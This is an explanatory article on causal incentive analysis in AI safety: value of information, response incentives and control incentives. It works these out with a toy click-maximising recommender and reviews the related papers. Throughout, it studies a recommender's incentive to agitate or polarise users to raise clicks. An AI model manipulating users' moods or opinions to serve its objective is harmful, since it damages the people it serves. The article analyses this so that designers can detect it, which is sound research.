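# Response incentives, value of information and control incentives: how to tell whether an agent treats a human state as an input or a target

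## The question, and the causal diagram used to answer it

Incentive analysis, a part of AI safety research, works out what an agent can gain given its objective and surroundings. An agent here is any system that chooses among options to score well on an objective. The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, graphs of causes and effects where some nodes represent the agent's decisions and others represent its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Much of the work concerns agents that deal with people, because the same objective can reward an agent both for learning about a person and for changing that person.

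The usual example is a recommender that picks posts for a user and whose developers score it by the clicks it collects. The user's opinions affect that score. The recommender can get more clicks by choosing posts that fit the user's existing opinions, or by showing posts that move the user towards opinions that lead to more clicks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes designers who want the recommender to do the first but fear it will do the second, since polarising content may make a user's clicks easier to predict. Observing the recommender will not always show which it is doing, because either strategy may involve showing a lot of political content to someone with strong political views.

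Three concepts help to separate the cases. They apply to any human state, meaning any variable that describes a person, such as a mood, an opinion, a level of reliance or an instruction. The state has value of information if the agent would gain by knowing it before deciding. There is a response incentive on the state if the agent's decision must track it. There is an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, if the agent gains by changing the state. A human state is an input if the decision depends on it, and a target if the decision affects the agent's own utility through it.

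The answers can differ. A recommender might perform better with information about a user's mood but have no way to get it. An agent that follows an instruction exactly may have no influence over what the instruction will be.

### Where the concepts come from

Value of information comes from decision analysis, which aims to help people make better decisions. Howard defined it in 1966 as a measure of how much better a decision-maker could do by learning a fact before choosing. In 1986, Shachter added value of control, which measures how much better the decision-maker could do by setting the fact. Analysts in the same field drew their problems as influence diagrams, with separate symbols for decisions, chance events and utilities. In AI safety, Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do if its training succeeds, rather than to advise people on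 what to choose.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) contains an early version of this idea, based on two concepts. There is an observation incentive for a variable when it has positive value of information, and an intervention incentive when it has positive value of control. In the paper's example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the system sees only a step count from a fitness tracker. There is still an observation incentive for physical activity, because the system would do better if it knew how active the user was. There is also an intervention incentive on physical activity, which affects fitness directly, and another on the tracker's firmware, since better firmware would make the step count more accurate.

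These two concepts cover what would be useful to know or to control, whether or not the agent can do either. Everitt and colleagues noted this problem in 2019. If the decision has no influence on a variable, then on a literal reading of the model the agent can do nothing about it, and they compare the case to wishing that gravity were weaker. A later introduction on the Alignment Forum, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, gives the example of Mr Jones, who may value control over the weather because he cares how green his grass is. Concepts that include variables the agent can't influence are too broad for someone who wants to know whether a recommender will try to influence its users.

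Carey, Langlois, Everitt and Legg introduced the response incentive and the control incentive in a 2020 workshop paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Both concepts take account of what the agent can do, since a response incentive requires that the variable influence the decision through something the agent observes, and a control incentive requires that the decision influence the variable. The joint paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2021 combined this work with the 2019 material and proved a rule for identifying each concept from a diagram. An extended version is a chapter of Carey's 2024 Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, and the authors revised it again in June 2025. It adds impact incentives, which also cover changes an agent causes as a side effect.

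The concepts remain in use. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the underlying models to economic problems in which the agent's options are limited, for instance by how much money it has. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites the split between response and control incentives and describes the analysis as descriptive, meaning that it takes a causal graph and identifies what the agent has an incentive to do. That description is fair, because the procedure does not alter the agent.

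### A recommender in four nodes

The running example reduces the recommender to one user with one mood. The user's mood before the agent acts is the earlier state, H0, which is agitated with probability 0.4 and otherwise calm. The agent's decision, D, is whether to show neutral or provocative posts. Neutral posts leave the mood unchanged. Provocative posts agitate a calm user with probability 0.6 and leave an agitated user agitated. The resulting mood is the later state, H1. The agent's utility, U, is the number of clicks, which depends on the posts and the later state. The numbers are invented.

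| Posts | Later state calm | Later state agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 clicks | 2 clicks |
| Provocative | 1 click | 6 clicks |

Provocative posts do badly with a user who stays calm and very well with one who is agitated, whatever made that user agitated.

The diagram has four nodes and four arrows. H0 points to H1 because moods tend to last. D points to H1 because posts can change a mood, and to U because the kind of post also affects clicks directly. H1 points to U. Missing arrows are assumptions too. Because there is no arrow from H0 to U, the earlier mood can affect clicks only through the later one.

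An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before it decides. In the base case no arrow points to D, so the agent chooses its posts without observing the user's mood. Adding an information link from H0 to D would let the agent observe the mood without changing any of the other numbers, because the decision node has no formula until the agent supplies one.

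The diagram uses two nodes for a single mood to avoid a loop. With only one node, an agent that both observes and affects the mood would need an arrow from the mood to the decision and another from the decision back to the mood. Causal influence diagrams do not allow loops, because one computes the value of each node from the values of its causes, and a loop has no starting point. Everitt and colleagues likewise define value of information only for variables that are not downstream of the decision, since an agent cannot observe the result of an action before it acts.

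Splitting the state by time removes the loop. The 2021 paper's diagram of a recommender therefore has one node for the user's original opinions and another for those opinions after the posts have influenced them. The same method works for non-psychological states. Benthall and Lujan's model of a consumer who lives for two periods has a separate bank balance for each period, and the consumer's spending in the first period helps determine the balance in the second.

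Because of this split, we have to specify which mood we mean before asking whether the user's mood is an input or a target. In this diagram H0 can only be an input to the decision, since it comes before anything the agent does, and H1 can only be a target. A mood in the ordinary sense, which lasts over time, may well be both. If the agent chooses posts again tomorrow, today's H1 becomes tomorrow's earlier state, so the agent may then read the node it could influence today. The tests in the 2021 paper deal with one decision at a time. Everitt and colleagues consider that enough for supervised learning (where a system learns to predict labels), for choosing among options whose rewards vary with the context, and for choosing a whole strategy for a longer task at once.

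### Policies and the best policy

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what the agent observes to what it decides. In the base case the agent observes nothing, so its policy can only be "always neutral", "always provocative" or a random choice between them. If the agent observed H0, it could also use rules such as "provocative posts for agitated users, neutral posts for calm ones".

An optimal policy is one that yields the highest attainable expected utility. Neutral posts leave 60 percent of users calm and 40 percent agitated, so they earn on average

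0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 clicks.

For provocative posts one first needs the chance that the user ends up agitated. That is 0.4 for users who were agitated from the start, plus 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for calm users whom the posts agitate, or 0.76 in all. The average is then

0.76 × 6 + 0.24 × 1 = 4.8 clicks.

Provocative posts earn one more click than the other kind. Choosing between the two at random earns a number of clicks in between, so "always provocative" is the only optimal policy in the base case.

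All three tests concern optimal policies, so they describe the problem that developers have set. A particular trained recommender may fall short of the optimum or reach it by an unexpected route. Some problems have several optimal policies, and the agent may follow any of them. If even one of these ignores the user's mood, the agent can perform optimally without tracking it. The definitions of response and control incentives therefore require a condition to hold under every optimal policy.

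### Observing a state and setting it

The three questions depend on the difference between learning a variable's value and setting it. In Carey's example, a sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is usually healthy when the sprinkler is on. Someone who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. If they instead transplant healthy grass onto the lawn, they learn nothing about the sprinkler, and the probability stays at 0.5. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention. In the model, an intervention replaces whatever normally determines the variable with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model as it was. The effects then travel only in the direction of the arrows.

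The same is true of the recommender. Suppose the agent always shows provocative posts and an observer finds the user agitated afterwards. The chance that the user was agitated from the start rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / 0.76, or about 0.53. If someone had agitated the user by other means after the posts, such as a rude phone call, the chance would have stayed at 0.4. Intervening on the earlier state, however, does change what happens later. Provocative posts earn an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 clicks if H0 is set to calm, and 6 if it is set to agitated.

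A third kind of question, the counterfactual, goes beyond observing and setting. For example, if a user saw provocative posts and is now agitated, what mood would the same user be in if the posts had been neutral? Probabilities alone do not always determine the answer. Carey gives two models of the lawn that predict the same observations and the same result for every intervention, but differ on a counterfactual. Given that the lawn is healthy, the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 0.9 in one model and 1 in the other.

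A structural causal influence model makes such questions answerable by giving each variable other than the decision a fixed formula. All randomness comes from background variables that are independent of one another. In the recommender example, suppose each user is susceptible to provocation with probability 0.6, regardless of mood. The user ends up agitated if they were already agitated, or if the posts were provocative and the user is susceptible. With neutral posts, the user's later mood would therefore have been the same as their initial mood, H0.

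The formal test for control incentives needs a counterfactual in which the agent shows one kind of post while the user's mood is what another kind would have produced. It isolates the part of the effect that runs through the user. Everitt and colleagues define this counterfactual for the recommender's clicks and the user's opinions. Carey acknowledges that no experiment can show the same user two different sets of posts at the same moment, so estimates of such quantities rest on assumptions that experiments cannot fully check.

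### When an observation carries no news

Whether one variable carries information about another depends on what the observer already knows. In the 2019 calorie example, the system also receives an estimate of distance walked, which software computes from the step count alone. Distance is related to physical activity, and physical activity to fitness. But a system that already has the step count learns nothing more about the user's activity from the estimate.

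d-separation is a way to detect such cases from the arrows. To find out whether X can carry news about Y for an observer who knows a certain set of nodes, one traces every path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks each node along the way.

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes through B unless the observer knows B.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes through B only if the observer knows B or something downstream of it.

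A single blocked node closes a path. If every path between X and Y is closed, the two are d-separated, and X gives no new information about Y, whatever the model's parameters are. For example, the distance estimate gives no new information about fitness because its path to fitness runs back through the step count, which the system knows.

The recommender shows why two independent causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. H1 is a collider on the path from the earlier mood to the posts, because both of them point to it. In the base case the agent picks posts without observing the mood, so the chance that the user was agitated earlier is 0.4 whichever posts the user saw. Suppose an observer also learns that the user ended up agitated. If the posts were neutral, the user must have been agitated from the beginning. If they were provocative, the chance of earlier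 agitation is only about 0.53, since the posts may have caused the later agitation.

The same rules show when the earlier mood helps predict clicks. An observer who knows the posts and the later mood learns nothing more about clicks from the earlier mood, because the chain from H0 through H1 to U is closed at H1 and the path through the collider is closed at D. This matches the table, whose entries depend only on the posts and the later mood. If the observer knows only the posts, the chain through H1 is open and the earlier mood is informative. With provocative posts, the expected clicks are 4 for a user who began calm and 6 for a user who began agitated. An agent about to choose its posts is in much the same position, since it can consider each option in turn but cannot yet see the later mood.

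### What a graph admits and what a model has

So far the recommender has come with all its numbers. In practice people often know which variables affect which others and have only a rough idea by how much. The literature therefore keeps the graph, which contains only nodes and arrows, apart from the model, which adds the formulas and probabilities. A model has an incentive or does not have it. A graph admits an incentive if at least one way of filling in the numbers produces it. (In 2019 Everitt and colleagues wrote that a graph is "compatible with" an incentive, which means the same.)

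Suppose the table gave provocative posts 1 click from an agitated user instead of 6. Neutral posts would then do better with every user, earning 5 clicks against 1 if the user is calm and 2 against 1 if the user is agitated. The agent should show neutral posts whatever the mood and would gain nothing by knowing the mood first, so this model has no value of information for H0. The graph does not change, and it still admits value of information because other numbers in the table would produce it.

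If the graph does not admit an incentive, no set of numbers will create it, so a designer can rule it out without measuring anything. An incentive that the graph does admit may still be absent from the actual system. For graphs with a single decision, the rules for reading off incentives are sound and complete. They are sound because any incentive they exclude is absent from every model with that graph. They are complete because they exclude every incentive that the arrows alone can rule out, so excluding any more would require looking at the numbers.

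Carey cites a result that variables that are not d-separated are dependent in almost all models with that graph. This does not show that almost all models have the incentives their graph admits because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an observation can be related to the agent's utility without changing the best utility the agent can attain. In the altered table, for example, a calm user still clicks more than an agitated one, but the agent has no use for that information.

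The graphical method has two limits. It does not measure the strength of incentives, so if a graph admits both a harmless incentive and a harmful one, the method cannot show which will dominate. Its conclusions also depend on whether the arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be manageable, because many of the arrows follow from how the developers build the agent and define its objective. For a recommender, that seems right about the information links and about what counts as a click, but less so about the arrow from posts to mood, which is a claim about people. A developer who believes that posts do not affect moods will leave that arrow out, and the diagram will then show no control incentive on the user's mood, even if posts do affect it.

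## Testing for value of information: would the agent gain by knowing?

In the base case the recommender shows provocative posts to everyone, because it cannot tell calm users from agitated ones. Value of information measures how many clicks it loses by not knowing. To find it, one solves the decision problem twice, once with the agent observing the variable before it decides and once without, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Then

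value of information = best expected utility with the observation − best expected utility without it.

The agent chooses a new policy for each version of the problem. If a recommender instead kept showing provocative posts to everyone, it would earn 4.8 clicks whether or not it could see the user's mood. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the comparison makes sense only for an agent that adapts to the version it is in.

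### The value of knowing the user's mood

If the recommender observes the earlier mood, H0, it can choose posts for calm and agitated users separately. The table shows the expected clicks from each kind of user.

| Earlier mood (H0) | Share of users | Neutral posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 | 5 clicks | 4 clicks |
| Agitated | 0.4 | 2 clicks | 6 clicks |

The best policy is to show neutral posts to calm users and provocative posts to agitated ones, which earns

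0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4 clicks.

Without the observation the best policy earns 4.8, so the value of information for H0 is 0.6 clicks per user.

All of this gain comes from calm users. The uninformed recommender shows them provocative posts and earns 4 clicks from each, while the informed one shows them neutral posts and earns 5. Agitated users get provocative posts either way, so knowing that a user is agitated adds no clicks. An observation has value only if it would sometimes change what the agent chooses.

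If the recommender had to put users off with a short questionnaire to learn their mood, it would still gain as long as the questionnaire lost it fewer than 0.6 clicks per user. Decision analysts also call this 0.6 the value of clairvoyance. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) adds, citing Raiffa, that for sums of money the difference only approximates the value of information, because paying for information leaves a person with less money, which may change how they feel about the remaining risks. This problem does not arise for an agent that simply adds up clicks.

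Most real observations are less reliable than this one. Suppose the recommender can't see the user's mood but has a signal, such as typing speed, that is right for 80 percent of users whatever their mood. When the signal reads "calm", the user is calm 86 percent of the time, and neutral posts do slightly better than provocative ones (4.57 clicks against 4.29). When it reads "agitated", provocative posts do much better. Following the signal earns 4.96 clicks on average, so the signal is worth 0.16 clicks. Value of information depends on what else the agent observes, so learning the true mood is worth only the remaining 0.44 clicks to a recommender that already has the signal.

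For an agent acting alone, the value of information can be zero but never negative, because the agent can ignore the observation and follow any policy it could have followed without it.

### Materiality: the same test for something already observed

If the agent already observes a variable, one can reverse the comparison by removing the observation. The observation is material if removing it lowers the best expected utility the agent can achieve. In the version of the example where the recommender sees H0, the observation is material because removing it lowers that utility by 0.6 clicks.

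Everitt and colleagues (2021) define value of information through materiality. To test a variable the agent does not observe, they add the missing information link and check whether the new observation is material. This turns Howard's quantity into a yes-or-no property, which is easier to read off a graph.

Carey extends the definition to sets of observations, which helps when two inputs duplicate each other. Suppose the recommender gets two identical readings of the user's mood. Removing either one doesn't reduce clicks, so neither is material by itself, but removing both reduces clicks by 0.6. A developer who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that the recommender gained nothing from knowing the user's mood.

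Decision analysts mostly wanted to find immaterial observations to save work. If an agent has one two-valued observation and chooses between two kinds of posts, dropping the observation cuts the number of non-random policies to compare from four to two. The saving grows exponentially with the number of observations. AI safety researchers are more interested in what the agent would use, including things it does not yet observe.

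### The graphical test

The full procedure starts from the arrows and needs the numbers only in its last step.

1. Check that the decision does not affect the variable, either directly or through other variables.
2. Add an information link from the variable to the decision if there isn't one.
3. Check that a path of arrows leads from the decision to utility. An agent that cannot affect its utility has no use for information.
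4. Treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known, and look for an open path between the variable and a utility that the decision affects. If there is one, the variable is a requisite observation. If there is none, it is nonrequisite and its value is zero.
5. For a requisite observation, fill in the numbers and compute the two optimal results.

In the test for H0, only D counts as known, because the recommender has no other observations. The path H0 → H1 → U is open because the agent has not seen the later mood when it decides. H0 is therefore requisite, and the calculation gives 0.6.

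H1 fails at the first step because posts affect the later mood, so an information link from H1 back to D would create a loop. We can still test causes of H1 that precede the decision, such as whether a user is susceptible to provocation, which we can draw as a separate node. A recommender that observed susceptibility would show provocative posts to the 60 percent of users who are susceptible, all of whom would become agitated and give 6 clicks each. It would show neutral posts to the rest, who give 3.8 clicks on average. The average across all users is 5.12 clicks, so knowing who is susceptible is worth 0.32 clicks per user.

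Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one observation has no value. Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn, and he knows the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The forecast is requisite because a path runs from it back to the weather, which he has not yet observed, and on to the greenness of the grass. The weather itself would also be worth knowing. No open path runs from the newspaper to the grass, so whatever the probabilities, he would do just as well without knowing whether it had arrived.

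The result can change when designers take away another input. Everitt and colleagues consider a university system that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these, so it is nonrequisite. Race has no value of information as long as the system sees the high school, because that observation closes the path from race to grades. If the designers remove the high school from the inputs, the path opens and the system could predict better by knowing an applicant's race. (Whether the system's predictions respond to race is a separate question, and in this example the answers differ.)

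### Why the graphical test works

Soundness follows from d-separation. If every path from the variable to utility is closed, then once the agent knows its other observations, the variable makes no difference to the expected utility of any option. The same option is best whatever the variable's value, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the variable. According to Everitt and colleagues in 2019, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon had proved soundness in 1998, and Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001.

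Completeness, which took longer to prove, requires that for every graph with an open path, at least one set of numbers gives the variable positive value. This does not follow from d-separation alone, because utility can depend on a variable that the agent has no use for, as in the altered click table.

As another example, suppose the mood signal is right for only 70 percent of users instead of 80. The signal and the clicks are still dependent, since users whose signal reads "calm" click less on provocative posts than others. But even these users give provocative posts more clicks on average than neutral posts, 4.44 compared with 4.33. The recommender should therefore show provocative posts whatever the signal reads, so the signal has no value. It has value only when it is right for more than about 73 percent of users.

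Proving completeness therefore requires constructing models where the agent cannot do its best without the observation. Everitt and colleagues do this with coin flips. In the simplest case, the variable is a fair coin, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent can always get 1 if it sees the coin but averages 0.5 if it doesn't, so the observation is worth 0.5. If the path from the variable to utility runs through other nodes without a collider, those nodes pass along the result of the flip.

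Paths with colliders need another construction, because the variable may then be informative about utility only if the agent also observes something else. For example, an agent might have to guess whether a user is calm or agitated today, where each mood is equally likely regardless of the mood the day before. The agent observes only whether the mood has changed since yesterday. Neither this observation nor yesterday's mood helps it guess on its own, but together they determine today's mood, so knowing yesterday's mood is worth 0.5 to the agent. The proof uses the same construction at every collider on the path.

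Nielsen and Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues find two faults in it. Taken literally, the earlier criterion treats the observation being tested as already known. This blocks every path from it, so the criterion would class the high school in the grades example as useless. The proof also assumes that an observation must be useful if utility depends on it. Everitt and colleagues put their own proof online in 2019. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim found the result independently in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim.

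### Several decisions

A recommender that chooses posts every day makes many decisions, and removing one nonrequisite information link can then make another nonrequisite. One therefore has to repeat the graphical test until no such links remain. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that this repeated test is complete for a large class of graphs, called soluble graphs. A graph is soluble if the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This always holds if the agent remembers everything, and it also holds if what the agent forgets no longer matters. For example, a recommender that sees the user's current mood every morning can forget yesterday's posts, since they affect today's clicks only through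 that mood. If it can neither see the mood nor remember the posts, the graph is not soluble, because what it should show today depends on yesterday's policy, which affects the user's likely mood.

The coin-matching proof fails here because a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose an early decision and a late decision can both depend on a coin, and the agent scores if the late decision matches it. The agent then doesn't need to use the coin in the early decision, because it can match the coin later. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second task. The early decision determines which of two hidden digits the agent will see, and the late decision must name one digit and its position. The agent can be sure of naming a digit correctly only if it names the one it saw, so the position reveals the early decision. The model also rewards a match between that position and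 the coin, so the early decision has to depend on the coin.

Their result doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. An agent whose reward depends only on its two decisions, for instance on whether they match, doesn't need to remember the first when making the second, because it can choose both in advance. The graph still has an open path between the first decision and utility, so the test fails to rule out value of information, even though remembering the first decision never has any value here.

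For graphs that are not soluble, no one has proved a complete test. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) starts from a case that the existing tests could not settle. An agent sees a coin and makes a first decision. Later it has to call the coin, but by then it can see only its first decision. It can use that decision to record the coin's side, choosing one option for heads and the other for tails, so remembering the decision is worth 0.5. Lee and Bareinboim had published a more powerful test in 2020 without showing that it was complete. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary, in that a wide class of graphs that fail it do allow the observation to have value. Whether the remaining conditions are necessary is still open.

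The calculation can also be hard when there are many decisions. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) presents a method that finds the exact value of information for a chance variable using a single model, rather than a separate model for each version of the problem. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies the largest gain in utility that a given improvement in information can bring. It proves that computing this gain for perfect information is NP-complete even when the agent forgets nothing, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

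### When other agents react

Everitt and colleagues point out that more information can lower an agent's expected utility when other agents are involved. The agent can always ignore an observation, but it cannot stop others from reacting to its access to that observation. In their example, an adversary behaves more cautiously on learning that the agent is better informed.

The paper does not work out a numerical case, but the recommender example can supply one. If users don't know that the recommender can see their mood, observing it raises clicks per visit from 4.8 to 5.4. Suppose users find out, dislike it and open the app a fifth less often. The recommender now gets 0.8 × 5.4 = 4.32 clicks for each visit users would have made before, which is less than the 4.8 it got without observing mood. Any fall in use of more than about 11 percent would wipe out the gain. Ignoring mood would help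 the recommender only if users believed it was doing so.

The single-agent calculation misses this because it treats the users' behaviour as fixed. Everitt and colleagues suggest using it only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study, such as the added observation. That assumption is reasonable if users never learn what a recommender observes, but risky for a product whose data collection is public. *What You Earn from What You Learn* leaves problems with more than one player to future work.

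### What a positive value shows about a human state

If the agent already observes a human state, positive value of information means that it needs the observation to do its best. If it does not observe the state, positive value means that it could do better if it did, though it may have no way to. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways the agent may get at least some of the information in practice. It may partly infer the state from what it can see, as their calorie adviser infers physical activity from a step count. If the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may also find a way of observing the state that the designers did not foresee, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

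The human state may also be an instruction. Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a model in which a person suggests an action at each step and an AI system decides what to do. The graph admits value of information for the suggestion, because the suggestion can carry information about the reward. This supports an earlier claim by the model's inventors that a system can learn about its reward from the orders it receives.

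Value of information can also separate two systems that have the same inputs. In the 1970s the University of California at Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women had applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues use the case to imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. The first uses it to fill each department with the right number of students. The second is secretly trying to change the balance of men and women, and uses the department as a clue to gender. Gender has no value of information for the first university but can have value for the second. Applying the test requires knowing the system's objective, which outsiders often do not. Developers who train a system can apply the test more easily because they set its objective and inputs.

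A positive value of information gives an agent a reason to find out about a person, but it does not show what the agent would do with the knowledge. In the running example, the user's earlier mood and susceptibility are both worth knowing. If the recommender learns the mood, it stops provoking calm users, and the share of users who end up agitated falls from 76 percent to 40 percent. If it learns who is susceptible instead, it provokes exactly the users its posts can agitate, and the share stays at 76 percent.

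## Testing for a response incentive: must the decision track the state?

The recommender would gain 0.6 clicks from knowing the user's earlier mood, but in the base case it cannot observe that mood. It shows provocative posts to everyone, so its decision is the same for calm and agitated users. A response incentive requires that the agent can react to the variable, has a reason to react, and cannot do its best without reacting.

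*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which affects attendance, so there is a response incentive on that number. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance. The lecturer has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, but has no reason to let them affect the decision.

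### The definition

Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive in two stages. A policy responds to a variable X if there is some value x, and some setting ε of the background variables, for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

D(ε) is the decision the policy produces if nobody interferes. D_x(ε) is the decision the same policy produces after someone sets X to x from outside. The background setting ε fixes everything otherwise left to chance, such as which user has opened the app, so the definition compares two versions of the same case. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

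Suppose the recommender observes the earlier mood, H0. Its only optimal policy is to show neutral posts to calm users and provocative posts to agitated ones. If someone agitates a calm user just before the user opens the app, the recommender switches from neutral to provocative posts. This policy responds to H0, and since no other policy is optimal, there is a response incentive on H0. If the recommender cannot observe the mood, agitating a user does not change the posts, so there is no response incentive.

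### The policy stays fixed

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues call the outside change a "post-policy intervention", meaning the agent has already chosen its policy and cannot revise it. In the test for value of information, by contrast, the agent chooses a new policy for each version of the problem.

The difference matters when the recommender cannot observe the user's mood. Suppose someone calms every user before they open the app. Provocative posts now get 4 clicks on average and neutral posts would get 5, so a recommender retrained for these users would switch to neutral posts. The recommender already in use cannot detect the change, so it keeps showing provocative posts and getting 4 clicks, which means it does not respond to the mood.

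With the policy fixed, the test describes the decisions of the deployed system rather than what the developers' next training run would produce. If the definition allowed retraining, many variables that affect clicks would count, including ones the recommender never observes.

### Every optimal policy must respond

Suppose a user who sees provocative posts and stays calm gives 3.5 clicks instead of 1. Calm users then give an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5 clicks on provocative posts, the same as on neutral ones. A recommender that observes the mood can show neutral posts to calm users and provocative posts to agitated users, or it can show provocative posts to everyone. Both policies average 5.4 clicks. The second ignores the mood, so there is no response incentive, although the trained recommender might well respond to the mood anyway.

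The same requirement applies when the recommender gets two identical readings of the mood. It can act optimally using either one alone, so neither reading has a response incentive. The mood itself still has one, because changing it changes both readings and every optimal policy has to use at least one of them.

### Finding a response incentive in a diagram

As with value of information, most of the work needs only the arrows.

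1. Test each of the agent's observations to see whether it is requisite.
2. Delete the information links from the nonrequisite observations. The graph that remains is the minimal reduction.
3. In the minimal reduction, look for a directed path from the variable to the decision, meaning a route that follows the arrows all the way. If there is none, no model with this graph has a response incentive on the variable.
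4. If there is a path, fill in the numbers, find the optimal policies and check whether all of them respond.

In the base case no arrow points to D, so there is no response incentive on anything. If the recommender observes H0, the arrow from H0 to D is requisite and stays in the graph, so there is a response incentive on H0. The later mood, H1, has no path to D in either version because it comes after the decision. Similarly, Mr Jones's decision about watering his lawn cannot respond to how green the grass later becomes.

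There can be a response incentive on a variable that the agent does not observe. If the recommender sees only typing speed, a path runs from the user's mood through typing speed to the decision. When typing speed identifies the mood correctly for 80 percent of users, the best policy uses it to choose posts. Changing a user's mood can then change their typing speed and therefore the posts they are shown, so there is a response incentive on mood. When typing speed is right for only 70 percent of users, the path still exists, but the best policy shows everyone provocative posts, so there is no response incentive.

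Deleting several links at once could be risky if two observations were each useless only because the agent had the other. The two identical mood readings are an example, since the recommender would lose 0.6 clicks if both were removed. But the readings are identical because of the model's numbers, which the graphical test doesn't use. Based on the arrows alone, each reading could add something to the other, so the test keeps both links. Everitt and colleagues prove that in a problem with one decision, an agent loses nothing by giving up all its nonrequisite observations together.

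### Why this procedure works

Soundness means that if the minimal reduction contains no path from X to the decision, at least one optimal policy does not respond to X. The proof takes any optimal policy and alters it to treat each nonrequisite observation as if it always had the same value. Mr Jones, for example, could act every morning as if the newspaper had arrived. The altered policy uses only requisite observations, and it is still optimal because the agent loses nothing by ignoring the others. If no path leads from X to any requisite observation, changing X cannot change the decision.

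To prove that the criterion is complete, Everitt and colleagues show how to build a model with a response incentive for any graph where the path exists. In a simple version, a hidden coin has the value 1 or −1. The agent gains 1 for naming the coin's value and loses 1 for naming the opposite value. X is always 1 unless someone intervenes, and the agent observes X multiplied by the coin's value. Without an intervention, the agent therefore sees the coin's value, and every optimal policy always names it correctly.

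If someone sets X to 0, the agent observes 0 whichever way the coin landed. Its decision can no longer depend on the coin, so for at least one side, the agent must sometimes decide differently from the correct decision it would otherwise have made. Every optimal policy therefore responds to X. For paths with colliders, the proof extends this model in the same way as for value of information.

In this model X never varies unless someone intervenes, so the agent would learn nothing by observing it. Similarly, if a recommender's mood sensor always works, knowing that it is working adds no clicks, but unplugging it would change which posts some users see.

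### Where the answer differs from value of information

As the hidden mood shows, a variable can have value of information without a response incentive if nothing carries it to the decision.

The opposite case arises when the agent observes an effect of the variable. Suppose bad news breaks on half of all days, and the recommender observes each user's mood but not the news. Ten percent of users are agitated whatever the news, 60 percent are agitated only if the news is bad, and 30 percent stay calm either way. On average, 40 percent are agitated, as in the original example. The optimal policy is also unchanged, because clicks still depend only on the posts and the later mood.

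If someone made the news bad on a quiet day, 60 percent of users would become agitated, and the recommender would show them provocative posts instead of neutral ones. There is therefore a response incentive on the news. But the news has zero value of information, because a recommender that already knows the user's mood earns 5.4 clicks whether or not it knows the news. In the diagram, the news influences the decision through the observed mood, and observing the mood also blocks the path by which the news could add information about clicks.

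If the recommender could observe neither variable, the news would be worth knowing. With that information, it would show provocative posts after bad news, earning 5.4 clicks, and neutral posts on quiet days, earning 4.7. The average is 5.05, which is 0.25 more than it earns without any observation.

| What the recommender observes | Variable tested | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
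| Nothing | Earlier mood | 0.6 clicks | No |
| Nothing | News | 0.25 clicks | No |
| Earlier mood | Earlier mood | 0.6 clicks | Yes |
| Earlier mood | News | 0 clicks | Yes |

An agent can observe a variable and need it, yet have no response incentive on it. Suppose a faulty sensor reports the wrong mood for a random half of users, and the recommender also sees a marker showing which half. The reading is useless without the marker, so the marker is worth 0.6 clicks. Moving a user from one half to the other before the sensor takes its reading reverses the reading, but the recommender corrects for the reversal and shows the user the same posts, because it uses the marker only to cancel the marker's effect on the reading.

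### Predicting students' grades

Everitt and colleagues also apply this test to the university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects grades only through the school.

The minimal reduction removes the nonrequisite link from gender to the predicted grade and keeps the link from the high school. This leaves a path from race through the high school to the predicted grade, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. It admits none on gender, even though gender is an input and race is not. The student's education, which connects the school to the actual grade, is worth knowing, but it has no path to the prediction, so the graph admits no response incentive on it.

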